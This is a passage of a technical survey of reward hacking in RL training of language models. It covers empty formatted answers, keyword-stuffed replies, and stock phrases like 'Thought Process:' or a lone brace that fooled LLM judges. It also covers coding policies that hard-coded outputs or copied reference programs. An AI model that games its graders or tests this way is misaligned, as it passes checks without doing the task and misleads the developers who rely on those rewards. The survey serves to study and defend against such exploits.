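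Ai2 has published the data and code, so readers can try to reproduce a rejected run. The final 8B run took 65 hours on eight processors, which would cost about $1,000 at $2 per processor-hour.

### Five paragraphs and no pen

Lambert and colleagues read answers from the runs on constraints and report in Appendix B.4 that some of the runs that had drifted furthest gave over-optimised answers. They show conversations from a run with a beta of 0.01 in which, by their description, the policy optimised against the verifier and produced no meaningful content. For contrast, they show five conversations from a run with a beta of 0.1, which they label as not over-optimised.

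The contrasting examples are more awkward than that label suggests. All five prompts ask for the length of a pen in centimetres, each with a different constraint:

- The answer must avoid three obscure words. The policy sensibly gives 14 to 15.5 cm.
- The answer must include "timberlike" and "unconnectedly". The policy estimates 15 to 20 cm, then works the words in by discussing what they might have to do with pens.
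- The word "craspedodromous" must appear 25 times. The policy declines to repeat it, for brevity.
- The letter e must appear 14 times. The policy says that a pen is about 15 cm long and adds that the letter appears 14 times. It appears 15 times.
- The answer must have five paragraphs separated by dividers. The policy writes only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", with dividers.

The last answer has the layout that the constraint requires but is useless to anyone who needs to measure a pen. It is also hard to classify. A verifier that counts paragraphs correctly accepts it, so it is not a false positive in the ordinary sense. If the developer wanted the reward to measure only formatting, the policy behaved as intended.

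That reading seems too generous to the answer. A developer who cared only about formatting would have no reason to attach each constraint to a real instruction. The reward was presumably meant to measure whether the policy carries out an instruction within a constraint, and this answer would earn full reward while ignoring the instruction. It is reward hacking, and the flaw is that the verifier doesn't check whether the instruction was carried out.

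A single answer cannot show whether the run was over-optimised. The policy at a beta of 0.1 may well have been improving overall, as the team's label implies, while sometimes giving an empty answer. At 0.01, empty answers were common enough for the team to present them as characteristic of the run. The appendix has only examples, so it cannot show when quality began to fall.

An example with invented numbers shows how beta could make this difference. Suppose a passing answer earns a reward of 10, and an honest policy passes 60 per cent of the time with almost no drift from the starting model, for an average reward of 6. Another policy always passes with an empty answer, but its KL divergence from the starting model is 50. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 5, so the empty policy nets 5, less than the honest one. With a beta of 0.01, the penalty is 0.5, and the empty policy nets 9.5. The two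 policies break even at a beta of 0.08, which is inside the range that the team tried.

In principle, the policy could do better than either. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the policy that maximises this kind of objective exactly:

best policy(y|x) = reference(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every passing answer has the same reward, so the formula multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. If the starting model wrote 99 real answers for every empty one among those that passed, the ideal policy would too. The objective therefore gives no preference to empty answers. The likely problem is that training never reaches this ideal. It reinforces whatever passes in the samples, and an empty answer that fits the constraint passes every time, while a real one passes only sometimes.

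On these prompts, the KL penalty was the only part of the objective that favoured a real answer over an empty one that also passed the check. Some later pipelines have dropped the penalty. *LORE* (2025), which describes a model for judging search results, removed it on the grounds that it limited exploration. Removing it is less risky when the verifier checks the answer that the user wanted. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the penalty's influence in RLVR less than other parts of the method.

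### Constraints that the policy had not practised

IFEval cannot detect this kind of hacking because it scores answers with the same sort of check as the training reward, and five empty paragraphs would pass both. It also uses the same 25 types of constraint as Tülu 3's training, so a higher score may mean only that the policy has learned those types.

To test this, Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), with 52 constraints outside the list. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another allows only words whose lengths are prime numbers. The team did not look at scores on this test while developing the model.

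| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before RLVR | 81.1 | 23.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, released | 82.4 | 24.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B before RLVR | 82.6 | 26.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, released | 83.2 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6 | 26.1 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval. The released 8B model scores 58 points lower on IFEval-OOD than on IFEval, but this gap overstates the overfitting because an IFEval-OOD constraint such as using only words of prime length is harder than reaching a word count. The change during RLVR is a fairer measure. The 8B model's IFEval-OOD score rose by 0.4 points, or one more prompt in every 250. Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than Tülu 3 8B on IFEval-OOD but lower on IFEval.

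Much of the overfitting came before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data included synthetic prompts written from the viewpoint of invented people, and about 30,000 of them used IFEval's constraint types. When the team left out all of these synthetic prompts, the fine-tuned model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but its score on IFEval-OOD, which tests similar tasks, barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0.

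A developer who relied on IFEval alone would have overestimated how well the model followed constraints it had not seen, and would have given too much credit to answers that satisfied a constraint but did nothing else. None of this is hacking, since the model did obey the familiar constraints. It is also not the usual kind of contamination, because the policy practised the types of constraint in the test, not the test prompts.

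The team dropped the constraint prompts from RLVR for the largest Tülu 3 model (405 billion parameters) after the prompts did not help much in early runs. The team trained the model on MATH alone for 75 steps, and its IFEval score still rose from 85.0 to 86.0.

### Adding a reward model's score

If a verifier ignores part of what matters, an obvious remedy is to add a reward model that scores the whole answer. Lambert and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, adding the reward model's score to the verified reward, and advise against it. The verifier alone gave better GSM8K scores, and the combination made results noisier, especially the average over all tests. (This comparison also contains the exception in which the most drift went with the highest average.)

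The Tülu 3 paper doesn't trace the noise to a cause, but a plausible one is that the reward model gives different scores to equally correct solutions. Suppose two solutions to a word problem are both correct, and the reward model scores them 3 and 8. The verifier gives each 10, so the totals are 13 and 18, and the whole difference comes from the reward model. The team trained that model on general preference data, which is a poor guide to arithmetic. As the policy solves more problems correctly, its learning depends more often on a general preference for one style over another.

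A reward model did help as the starting point for PPO's reward-predicting network, giving the best GSM8K scores and higher averages than starting from the DPO model. Errors in the network's predictions can make training less efficient, but a policy cannot earn reward by exploiting them, because the reward comes from the verifier.

The advice against adding scores is based on GSM8K, where the final number is nearly all the user wants. GSM8K provides little evidence about constraint prompts, where the verifier checks a side condition. Ai2 returned to constraint prompts the following year and reached a different conclusion.

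### IFBench and the cost of obedience

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, started from the overfitting that IFEval-OOD had exposed. They wrote IFBench, a test of 300 prompts covering 58 new types of constraint, and created another 29 types for training. They then trained the pre-RLVR 8B Tülu 3 model with GRPO on those 29 types and IFEval's 25, combining several constraints in one prompt. The reward was a weighted sum over the constraints that an answer satisfied. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still uses IFBench alongside IFEval.

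Greater variety in training helped. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for IFBench, but in its results that score belongs to a different model.) The 19-point gain on IFBench, which was held out of training, is far larger than Tülu 3's gain on IFEval-OOD. The learning was still somewhat tied to the training examples. For example, a model trained on maximum lengths of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on maximums of 1 to 20 did worse than one whose training range included the test range.

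The same model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a GPT-4 model, fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues nevertheless describe the harm as slight. The model's GSM8K score fell only from 84.3 to 83.2.

One proposed explanation for this over-optimisation is that models trained on checkable constraints rank them above the rest of the prompt. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models would write a decent recipe that breaks the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

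To measure over-optimisation, the team asked GPT-4.1 to grade answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts, but showed it each prompt without the constraint. GPT-4.1 gave higher grades to the model from before RLVR on both tests, although the model trained with RLVR satisfied more constraints.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a judge that hasn't seen the constraint will mark down any answer that the constraint makes strange, however well the answer does the task. For example, a good summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet would look bad. The comparison therefore mixes the unavoidable loss of quality from obeying a constraint with any avoidable loss from failing to do the task. A judge could separate the two if it saw the constraint and compared only answers that satisfy it.

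The paper gives a clearer example of over-optimisation. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to maximise its daily profit, and what that profit would be. It also requires at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The printed answer consists of the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview", repeated in bold.

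With a price cut of p yuan, the figures in the prompt give a profit of (40 − p)(20 + 25p) yuan, which reaches its maximum of 10,404 yuan when p is 19.6. A verifier could have checked this answer as easily as it counted words, but the reward covered only the constraints.

The team's training prompts may have encouraged such answers. The team attached constraints to randomly chosen instructions and screened out only constraints that contradicted each other, whereas for IFBench people checked by hand that each constraint suited its prompt. Some training prompts may therefore have left the policy no good way to satisfy both the task and the constraint, and it was rewarded only for meeting the constraint.

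### A reward with a threshold

Pyatkin and colleagues discuss these answers under the name of reward hacking and add that one could also call them over-optimisation. Their remedy is to bring a reward model back, but with less influence than in the GSM8K experiments. With V as the verifier's reward and S as the score from Tülu 3's reward model, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
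- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

They chose 7 because it is close to the reward model's average score. An answer that satisfies no constraint gains nothing from pleasing the reward model, and a score of 12 earns no more than a score of 8, which removes the incentive to push the score ever higher. The results after 1,100 steps were:

| Test | Before RLVR | Verifier only | Verifier and reward model |
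|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The combined reward avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but it also eliminated more than half of the gain on IFEval and about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the result as a good balance with slightly lower instruction-following performance, but the reduction is large on the unfamiliar constraints that IFBench was built to test.

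It is unclear how much of the difference between the combined and verifier-only runs comes from the reward. The paper's runs averaged 2,000 steps and normally used 16 answers per prompt, while the combined run took 1,100 steps and used eight. A verifier-only run stopped at 1,100 steps might also have kept more of its AlpacaEval score and gained less on IFBench. AlpacaEval also favours the combined reward, as it did R1's helpfulness reward.

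The formula can also fail to discourage empty answers when no good answer passes. Suppose that a prompt has one constraint, worth 1, and that the policy writes eight answers, of which one is good and passes, three are empty and pass, and four fail. With the verifier alone, GRPO gives all four passing answers an advantage of +1.00. With the combined reward, the good answer gets +2.46 and each empty one only +0.10. But if the good answer had failed its constraint, the three empty answers would each get +1.29 under either reward. The half-point penalty would have no effect because every passing answer would receive it, and GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others in its group.

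Prompts with several constraints make this worse. If each constraint is worth 1, an empty answer that satisfies four of them scores 3.5 after the deduction, while a correct and readable answer that satisfies two of them scores 3. On the flower-shop question, the answer with repeated keywords could still outscore one that found the right price. A stricter rule would give no reward to an answer that fails the reward model's threshold, however many constraints it satisfies. That rule would rely more on the reward model's judgement, which would increase the risk of the exploits that led DeepSeek to prefer rules.

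## Graders that accept wrong or empty answers

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek names two robust ways to mitigate reward hacking: rule-based rewards and a language-model grader that compares each answer with a reference answer. It finds the language-model grader most effective for "well-defined, concise answers, such as single-sentence or phrase-level responses". It says the method generalises poorly to open-ended generation and long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective.

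DeepSeek presents this as a finding from its own work. Before the supplement appeared in September 2025, other researchers had published training runs in which some graders failed on the short answers that DeepSeek considers safe.

### Correct answers that rules reject

A false negative, the opposite of a false positive, is a correct answer that the grader rejects. Researchers usually measure both errors with recall (the share of correct answers that the grader accepts) and precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct).

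Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three rule-based mathematics verifiers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets, sampled answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer as correct or incorrect. They later added a fifth set, WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, precision was at least 98 per cent throughout, but recall varied widely:

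| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise an average recall of 86 per cent on the mathematics sets. That matches the average for the VERL verifier, which mostly compares strings, while the other two verifiers average 92 and 93 per cent. The rules rejected correct answers such as 45° where the reference was π/4. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the questions whose answers are hard to match.

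False negatives waste some training signal. Suppose eight of sixteen answers are correct and the verifier rejects one of the correct ones for using degrees. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.88, the same as a wrong answer. The policy may learn to write its angles in radians, which does little harm. If the verifier can't match any correct answer to a question, all sixteen answers score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

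To recover this signal, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on DeepScaleR. The hybrid raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compares training with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and concludes that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important when answers are harder to verify.

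### How a rare false positive takes over

Random false positives do little harm, because the policy can't learn to produce them. If a verifier accepts a random 1 per cent of wrong answers and rejects a random 14 per cent of correct ones, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.86 and a wrong one 0.01. A pattern in wrong answers is dangerous when the grader accepts it more often than the policy can solve the question.

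Suppose a policy solves 4 per cent of the hard questions it attempts. At the start of training, one answer in a thousand consists only of a stock phrase, which the grader accepts 10 per cent of the time. If the grader makes no other mistakes, one answer in 10,000 is a false positive, and the grader's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) is 99.75 per cent. Someone who checked a few thousand of the policy's answers would probably find no grading errors.

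Now suppose that in each round the policy learns to reproduce the mix of phrases and honest attempts that the grader accepted in the round before. GRPO differs in its details, but it too favours whatever earns more reward. The phrase earns 2.5 times as much as an honest attempt, so the ratio of phrases to attempts grows by a factor of 2.5 each round:

| Round | Answers using the phrase | Average reward | Correct answers | Accepted answers that are wrong |
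|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.040 | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.042 | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 60% | 0.076 | 1.6% | 79% |
| 12 | 98% | 0.099 | 0.07% | 99% |

For the first four rounds, the reward curve looks like slow, ordinary progress. It then more than doubles as correct answers almost disappear.

False negatives make the phrase spread faster. If the grader also rejected 14 per cent of correct answers, an honest attempt would be rewarded only 3.4 per cent of the time, and the phrase would become the majority response in round 7 instead of round 8.

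The phrase can stop spreading if the policy gets better at mathematics. If the policy's honest success rate grew by a tenth each round, it would overtake the phrase's 10 per cent success rate in round 10, when the phrase would peak at about 12 per cent of answers. An exploit that spreads on hard questions may therefore never become common on easier ones.

### An opening brace for 0.3

Huang and colleagues saw this kind of takeover when they tried to improve the second grader in their hybrid. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68 to 73 per cent and its recall from 49 to 62 per cent.

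They then trained with it and, at each checkpoint, had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent check. The two rewards stayed close for about 450 steps, then the training reward rose sharply and GPT-4o's fell steeply. Each step used 1,024 questions with eight answers each, so the exploit took hold only after about 3.7 million answers.

Most of the exploits were a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. When asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3, the policy answered with an opening brace. In its written reasoning, the verifier treated the brace as the set {0.3} and accepted it on the grounds that a set with one number is equivalent to that number. The verifier had the reference answer in its prompt and seems to have used it to complete the policy's answer.

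The failure also appeared on two other training sets:

| Grader | DeepScaleR (six mathematics tests) | Skywork-OR1 (six mathematics tests) | WebInstruct-Verified (GPQA-Diamond, a science test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the original small model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned small model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

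The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, before the collapse, so the 55.6 makes the fine-tuned grader look harmless. The policy scored slightly lower on the science test after training than before.

The rules' high precision gave no protection because a hybrid sends the brace to the weaker grader after the rules reject it. The policy needs only one of the two to accept its answer.

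Huang and colleagues also tested the graders on fixed inputs, using 13 kinds of fake answer for 471 questions. The fine-tuned grader accepted 18.8 per cent of the fake answers on average, against 12.3 per cent for the model it came from. The original model still accepted empty symbols 23.6 per cent of the time, but the training run that used it as the grader showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. Based on the arithmetic above, another possible reason is that a policy that already solves about half of its training questions gains little from a symbol accepted about a quarter of the time. If so, hacking could have appeared with the same grader in a run on harder questions.

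### "Thought process:"

DeepSeek's claim concerns a language model that does all the grading, with no rule-based checks before it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge received the question, the smaller model's response and the reference answer, and replied yes or no.

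The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When Zhao and colleagues tested the finished policy on 5,000 other questions, 94 per cent of its responses contained only the words "Thought Process:", and another 3 per cent contained only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 per cent of the responses as correct. They say this result motivated the rest of their study.

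The run used a KL penalty with a beta of 0.01, but short responses incur little penalty of this kind. If the starting model gave the bare phrase once in a million responses, a policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of 13.8 from the starting model. Ignoring the run's normalisation of rewards, the penalty would be 0.14, compared with an average reward of about 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues then gave twelve judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. They used questions from five test sets, three of them in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of times that some of the judges accepted these responses, and the highest rate for any one response on any one test set:

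| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| general-verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the results still count against DeepSeek's claim at the time it was published. GPT-4o's highest acceptance rate was on GSM8K, for the response "Let's solve this problem step by step." Every reference answer in GSM8K is a single number, which is about as concise and well defined as an answer can be.

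Among Qwen judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined few false positives with good agreement with GPT-4o, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the question itself, matches its own solution to the reference, and accepts the response without properly reading it. The results of removing the question from the prompt fit that explanation. The 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 on MATH. It fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

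Huang and colleagues got a very different result for the same 72-billion-parameter model, which accepted only 1.2 per cent of their fake answers and 0.4 per cent of the empty symbols. Their usual prompt for judges without special training omits the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsense, which may explain much of the gap. If so, developers need to publish the prompt as well as the model's name for readers to estimate how easily the model can be fooled.

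### Repairs and how long they lasted

Prompting the judge to reason before its verdict, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, did not reliably help. The average fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent for the 7B model.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with training data. They took 160,000 graded answers from an earlier paper that some of them had co-written and added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, each labelled "no". Master-RM, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this mixture, accepted almost none of the empty responses and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. But the earlier paper's grader, Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same starting model on only the original 160,000 examples, already accepted just 1.1 per cent of the empty responses. The added sentences removed the remaining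 weak spots, such as Multi-sub RM accepting "Thought process:" about 11 per cent of the time on NaturalReasoning.

This test used ten known, fixed phrases, but a policy in training would keep trying other responses. A low false-positive rate on the test therefore can't establish that Master-RM would resist exploitation throughout a long training run. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader had also looked better on fixed data.

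The study did find a repair that lasted through training, which was to replace the fine-tuned grader with xVerify, a published three-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. xVerify accepted 0.4 per cent of the study's fake answers. Over 550 steps of training on DeepScaleR, its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004, and the policy's AIME 2024 score was highest at the end, at 21.7 per cent. At the same batch size, 550 steps come to about 4.5 million answers, compared with 5.3 million in R1-Zero's training. This was one run with a small policy, but it continued well past the point where the fine-tuned grader failed.

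Huang and colleagues recommend graders that give a verdict without written reasoning, partly because a fake answer can steer that reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out the reasoning is not enough, since the 72-billion-parameter judge in their collapsed run also replied only yes or no. The graders that did best in the two studies give direct verdicts and were specially trained to compare answers with references.

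A training run can also succeed with a weak grader. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the judge general-verifier accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8 per cent of MATH questions, yet the policies that Huang and colleagues trained with it did better than those trained with rule-based grading alone. Its successful runs are therefore poor evidence that it is safe to use with a stronger policy.

### A grader that preferred length

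A grader can also score answers too highly because they are long. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes this bias in its generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgements. MiniMax warns that the bias rewards wordy answers that lack substance. The company tried to measure and correct the bias before training, but found that this often failed to prevent the problem once training began.

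MiniMax monitored output length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy's outputs grew longer without getting better. It also clipped and normalised values to reduce the influence of extreme scores. The recalibration is similar to the retraining that DeepSeek had considered too resource-intensive for its reward models, but MiniMax treats it as a routine part of the run.

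Growing length is an ambiguous warning sign. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, where the extra reasoning may well have helped. *RL in Name Only* (2025) adds that GRPO can lengthen wrong answers even with a perfect grader, because it divides an answer's advantage evenly among its tokens, so longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token. With an advantage of −1, the penalty per token falls from 0.01 for a 100-token answer to 0.001 for a 1,000-token one.

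A developer can separate these causes by having the grader score the same answer with and without repetitive padding. If the padded version scores higher, the grader is biased. If the scores match, the extra length must come from somewhere else.

### Rubrics that change during training

Long research answers fall outside DeepSeek's claim, since no short reference can settle whether they are good. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model from Ai2 and its university partners to search the web and write such answers with citations. They graded it with rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each question. A judge model gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

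S = Σ(weight × judge's mark) ÷ Σ(positive weights)

For example, a question about a drug might have one criterion worth 3 points for naming its most serious side effect and another worth 2 points for citing a clinical trial. An answer that fully meets the first and half meets the second scores (3 + 1) ÷ 5, or 0.8.

A policy can exploit whatever the writer of a fixed rubric forgot to cover. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model copying retrieved text word for word to make its citations look precise. Their training rewarded citations separately, so a copied passage could earn credit for support without adding any analysis.

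To fix this, they have GPT-4.1 write new criteria at every training step. It receives several of the policy's answers to the same question, along with the search results behind them. It adds positive criteria for useful findings that the rubric lacks and negative ones for bad behaviors such as copying. In the drug example, a negative criterion with a weight of −2 would cut a copied answer's score from 0.8 to 0.4.

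To limit the amount of judging, the system drops any of these added criteria on which all the answers get the same mark, and keeps those whose marks vary most. This could weaken the defence when an exploit is either very rare or universal. If only one answer in sixteen copies, the marks vary little and the criterion may be dropped in favour of others. If all sixteen copy, the system drops the criterion, though an equal deduction would have had no effect under GRPO anyway. The method should work best when some answers copy and others don't, so GPT-4.1 has to detect the copying before it becomes universal.

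Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. That gain combines the effects of the changing rubrics, the fixed rubrics written before training, and the extra rewards for format, searching and citations, so it can't show how much the changing rubrics contributed. The benchmarks also use rubrics, although people wrote or checked them, and a policy that has learned to score well with a rubric judge may have an advantage there.

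Shao and colleagues released their data, code and model, but they used closed models to write the rubrics (GPT-4.1) and judge the answers (GPT-4.1-mini). Outsiders can inspect the prompts, and can rerun the training as long as OpenAI offers those versions, but they can't examine the judge's weights to see why it accepts a particular answer.

### What DeepSeek's claim still covers

The claim that rule-based graders resist hacking is well supported for questions with a short reference answer. Huang and colleagues found no hacking in their rule-only runs, where the main problem was that the rules failed to recognise some correct answers. The claim does not extend to rules that check only a side condition rather than the answer itself, as Tülu 3's empty paragraphs show.

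The claim about language-model judges is too broad, because a judge given a short reference answer still accepted a response with no answer in it. The claim is easier to defend for the use described in DeepSeek's supplement, where DeepSeek-V3 compared answers with references to help choose about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning R1. Those answers came from a checkpoint whose reinforcement learning had used only rule-based rewards for reasoning, so it had not been rewarded for exploiting V3's weaknesses. A mistake by V3 added a bad example to the data, but it did not feed back into a reward that would train the policy to repeat it.

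Using the same judge inside a reinforcement-learning loop would be riskier. DeepSeek's published example prompt gives V3 the question as well as the reference answer, and asks for an analysis before the verdict. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question made the judges they tested easier to fool, and that asking for an analysis first did not reliably protect them. They did not test V3, but its weights and the prompt are public, so anyone with enough computing power can measure how often it accepts an answer that contains only a colon.

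## Exploits in coding tasks scored by running the program

Running a program gives a definite output to compare with the expected one, whereas a judge that reads answers can accept an opening brace as a correct answer. The usual verifier for code runs the policy's program on a set of tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. The reward is either the share of tests passed, or 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise.

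Running a program shows what it outputs on the test inputs, but not how it produced that output. Developers of openly documented models have reported policies that copied a solution already on the machine, downloaded one, or did the calculation while the timer wasn't running.

### Partial credit and hard-coded outputs

Suppose a problem has ten tests, and the problem statement shows three of them as examples. A program can check for those three inputs and print stored outputs, which programmers call hard-coding. If the reward is the share of tests passed, hard-coding scores 0.3. Suppose the policy's genuine attempts solve the problem 5 per cent of the time and otherwise pass one test. They then average 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.15, which is half the score for hard-coding. If the reward requires passing all ten tests, genuine attempts average 0.05 and hard-coding scores 0.

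GRPO makes partial credit riskier because it divides each program's reward, minus the group mean, by the group's standard deviation. If one of sixteen programs scores 0.3 by hard-coding and the others score 0, its advantage is +3.87, the same as if it had scored 1 for a full solution. If another program in the group fully solves the problem and scores 1, the hard-coded program still has an advantage of +0.88.

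Under the all-or-nothing reward, a program that fails one test because a number overflows earns no more than a blank file, so more problems leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Hard-coding would still earn full reward if the three printed examples were the only tests.

In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder-14B, an open model from the Agentica project and Together AI, on about 24,000 programming problems with an all-or-nothing reward. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* explains that partial rewards could lead to reward hacking, and VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* gives the example of a model printing memorised answers to public tests. Both articles describe a precaution the developers took rather than reward hacking observed in training.

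Luo and colleagues found flawed or missing tests in public data sets, which gave misleading rewards or none and destabilised training. They kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, they also required at least five tests per problem and used the 15 hardest when there were many.

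Running the official solution finds tests that reject correct programs, but not tests so easy that wrong programs pass them. Choosing hard tests helps. If a wrong program fails only one of a hundred tests, 15 picked at random would catch it 15 per cent of the time. Because the team released the data, outsiders can look for problems that a hard-coded program would pass. This is worth doing because Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reuses the same problems and would inherit any weak tests.

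Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. When they tried giving partial credit for kernels that merely compiled or ran, the policy over-optimised for those steps, for example by writing kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. The policy was earning a reward that the team had chosen to offer for unfinished work, and it broke no prohibition by doing so.

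### How DeepSeek built its tests

DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, another competition site. Neither site's original tests were publicly available, so DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek prompted it for inputs large enough to make incorrect programs exceed the time limit. In the published example, the problem is to count certain substrings, and the generators produce long random strings, strings of one repeated character and strings of two alternating characters. A string of 100,000 characters has about 5 billion substrings, so a program that checks each of them will run out of time.

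DeepSeek then ran correct submissions against the tests to find and discard invalid ones. From the remaining tests, it chose sets that exposed the faults in incorrect submissions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* states that the final tests separated correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The hidden tests should stop a policy from earning reward by storing the printed examples, because their inputs are different. They should also catch slow programs and the mistakes that human competitors commonly make. They protect less well against mistakes absent from DeepSeek's collection, and a policy that writes millions of programs may find some. Good tests also don't help if a program can read the expected outputs from a file on the same machine.

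DeepSeek describes this method in its account of the examples used to fine-tune R1 before reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement-learning problems, it mentions hidden tests but doesn't say where they came from. The 7,655 problems could make up at most 45 per cent of the 17,000 competition problems in that stage. DeepSeek also lists 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, although a table in the same document gives 17,000 for both kinds together. It uses unit tests supplied with each task to check whether the bug is fixed. If the policy can see those tests, it could write code that treats their inputs as special cases.

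The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a way to build tests without human submissions. For tasks answered in a single reply, models write candidate tests, and the team keeps those on which independently generated solutions agree most. However, the solutions may share a mistake. If six of ten make the same mistake on an empty list, the test will require the wrong output and reject a correct program. A policy that learns the mistake from such tests isn't hacking, because a correct program would not earn the reward.

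### Copying the reference program

Speed is harder to score than correctness, and kernel writing requires both. Baronio and colleagues used KernelBench, a set of tasks that each give a reference program written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The policy must replace it with a version in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its processors, that gives the same output, preferably faster. The score for a correct kernel was

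S = 0.3 + (time taken by the reference ÷ time taken by the kernel)

and an incorrect kernel scored 0.

Their early experiments used small models, including one with seven billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The researchers observed frequent reward hacking but give no rate. Some answers copied the PyTorch reference, some contained a broken kernel and an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if it failed, and others reused the reference program's method.

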